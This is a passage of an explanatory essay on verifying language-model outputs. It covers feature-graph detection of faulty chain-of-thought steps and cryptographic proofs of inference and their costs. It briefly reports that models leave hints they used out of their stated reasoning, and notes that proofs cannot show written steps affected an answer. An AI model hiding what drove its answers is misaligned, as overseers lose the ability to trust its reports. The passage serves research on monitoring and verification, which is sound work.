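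In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao and colleagues trace how a language model's internal features influence one another as it writes a reasoning step. The patterns differ enough between correct and incorrect steps to predict errors, and the researchers could correct some of the model's faulty reasoning by changing individual features. The patterns also differ between kinds of task, so a detector that works for arithmetic may not work for logic.

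The percentages in these studies describe a model's behaviour over many questions, but a certificate would have to cover one particular answer. Knowing that a model mentions its hints 39% of the time doesn't show whether it left one out of that answer.

### Cryptographic proofs that a model ran

A user who sends a question to a company's server can't see which model answers it. The company might substitute a cheaper one. Cryptographic proofs of inference can rule this out without revealing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A typical protocol works like this:

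1. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a short string that fixes them without disclosing them.
2. It expresses the model's calculation as a large system of arithmetic equations.
3. It runs the model on the user's question and produces a proof that the committed weights, the question and the response satisfy the equations.
4. The user checks the proof, which takes far less work than the company spent on producing it.

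Unlike a proof term, such a proof leaves a tiny chance that a false claim passes, and it relies on cryptographic assumptions. Its main drawback is cost:

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | GPT-2 | 117 million | 599 seconds |
| ZKTorch | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference |
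| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass |

The figure for GPT-2 comes from *ZKTorch* (2025) itself. The others appear in *DiFR* (2025), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The rows aren't strictly comparable because the hardware differs. Checking a proof is much faster than producing it, taking 12 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.4 seconds for zkLLM's proof about Llama-2-7B.

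*DiFR* cites an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a response of 2,000 tokens. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. But a model of this type computes a prediction at each position when it reads a text, so a company could in principle prove a finished response with a single pass over it. The 803-second proof already covers a sequence of about that length, according to *Toward Web 4.0*. Even so, a user would wait more than thirteen minutes for a proof about a model that is small by current standards.

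Proofs can also require a lot of memory. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer, and its attention circuit needs more than 128 GB at a width of 512, which is narrower than GPT-2's layers. *zkComposer* (July 2026) still describes producing a proof as taking substantially more computation than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that needs less computation. It commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along one path through the network. The user can check them in 12 milliseconds, but doesn't get a proof of the whole calculation.

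All these methods certify that a calculation took place, regardless of what the calculation means. If a model writes "6 × 20 = 130" and answers 197, the company can still produce a correct proof that the model generated this output. The equations cover every multiplication inside the network, but they don't identify any of them as the multiplication of 6 by 20 or as a step in an argument. The model read its written steps before it answered, but the proof would be just as valid if those steps had no effect on the answer.

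A company could also prove two runs, one with the original steps and one with 120 changed to 130. The user would then have certified evidence of how that change affected the answer.
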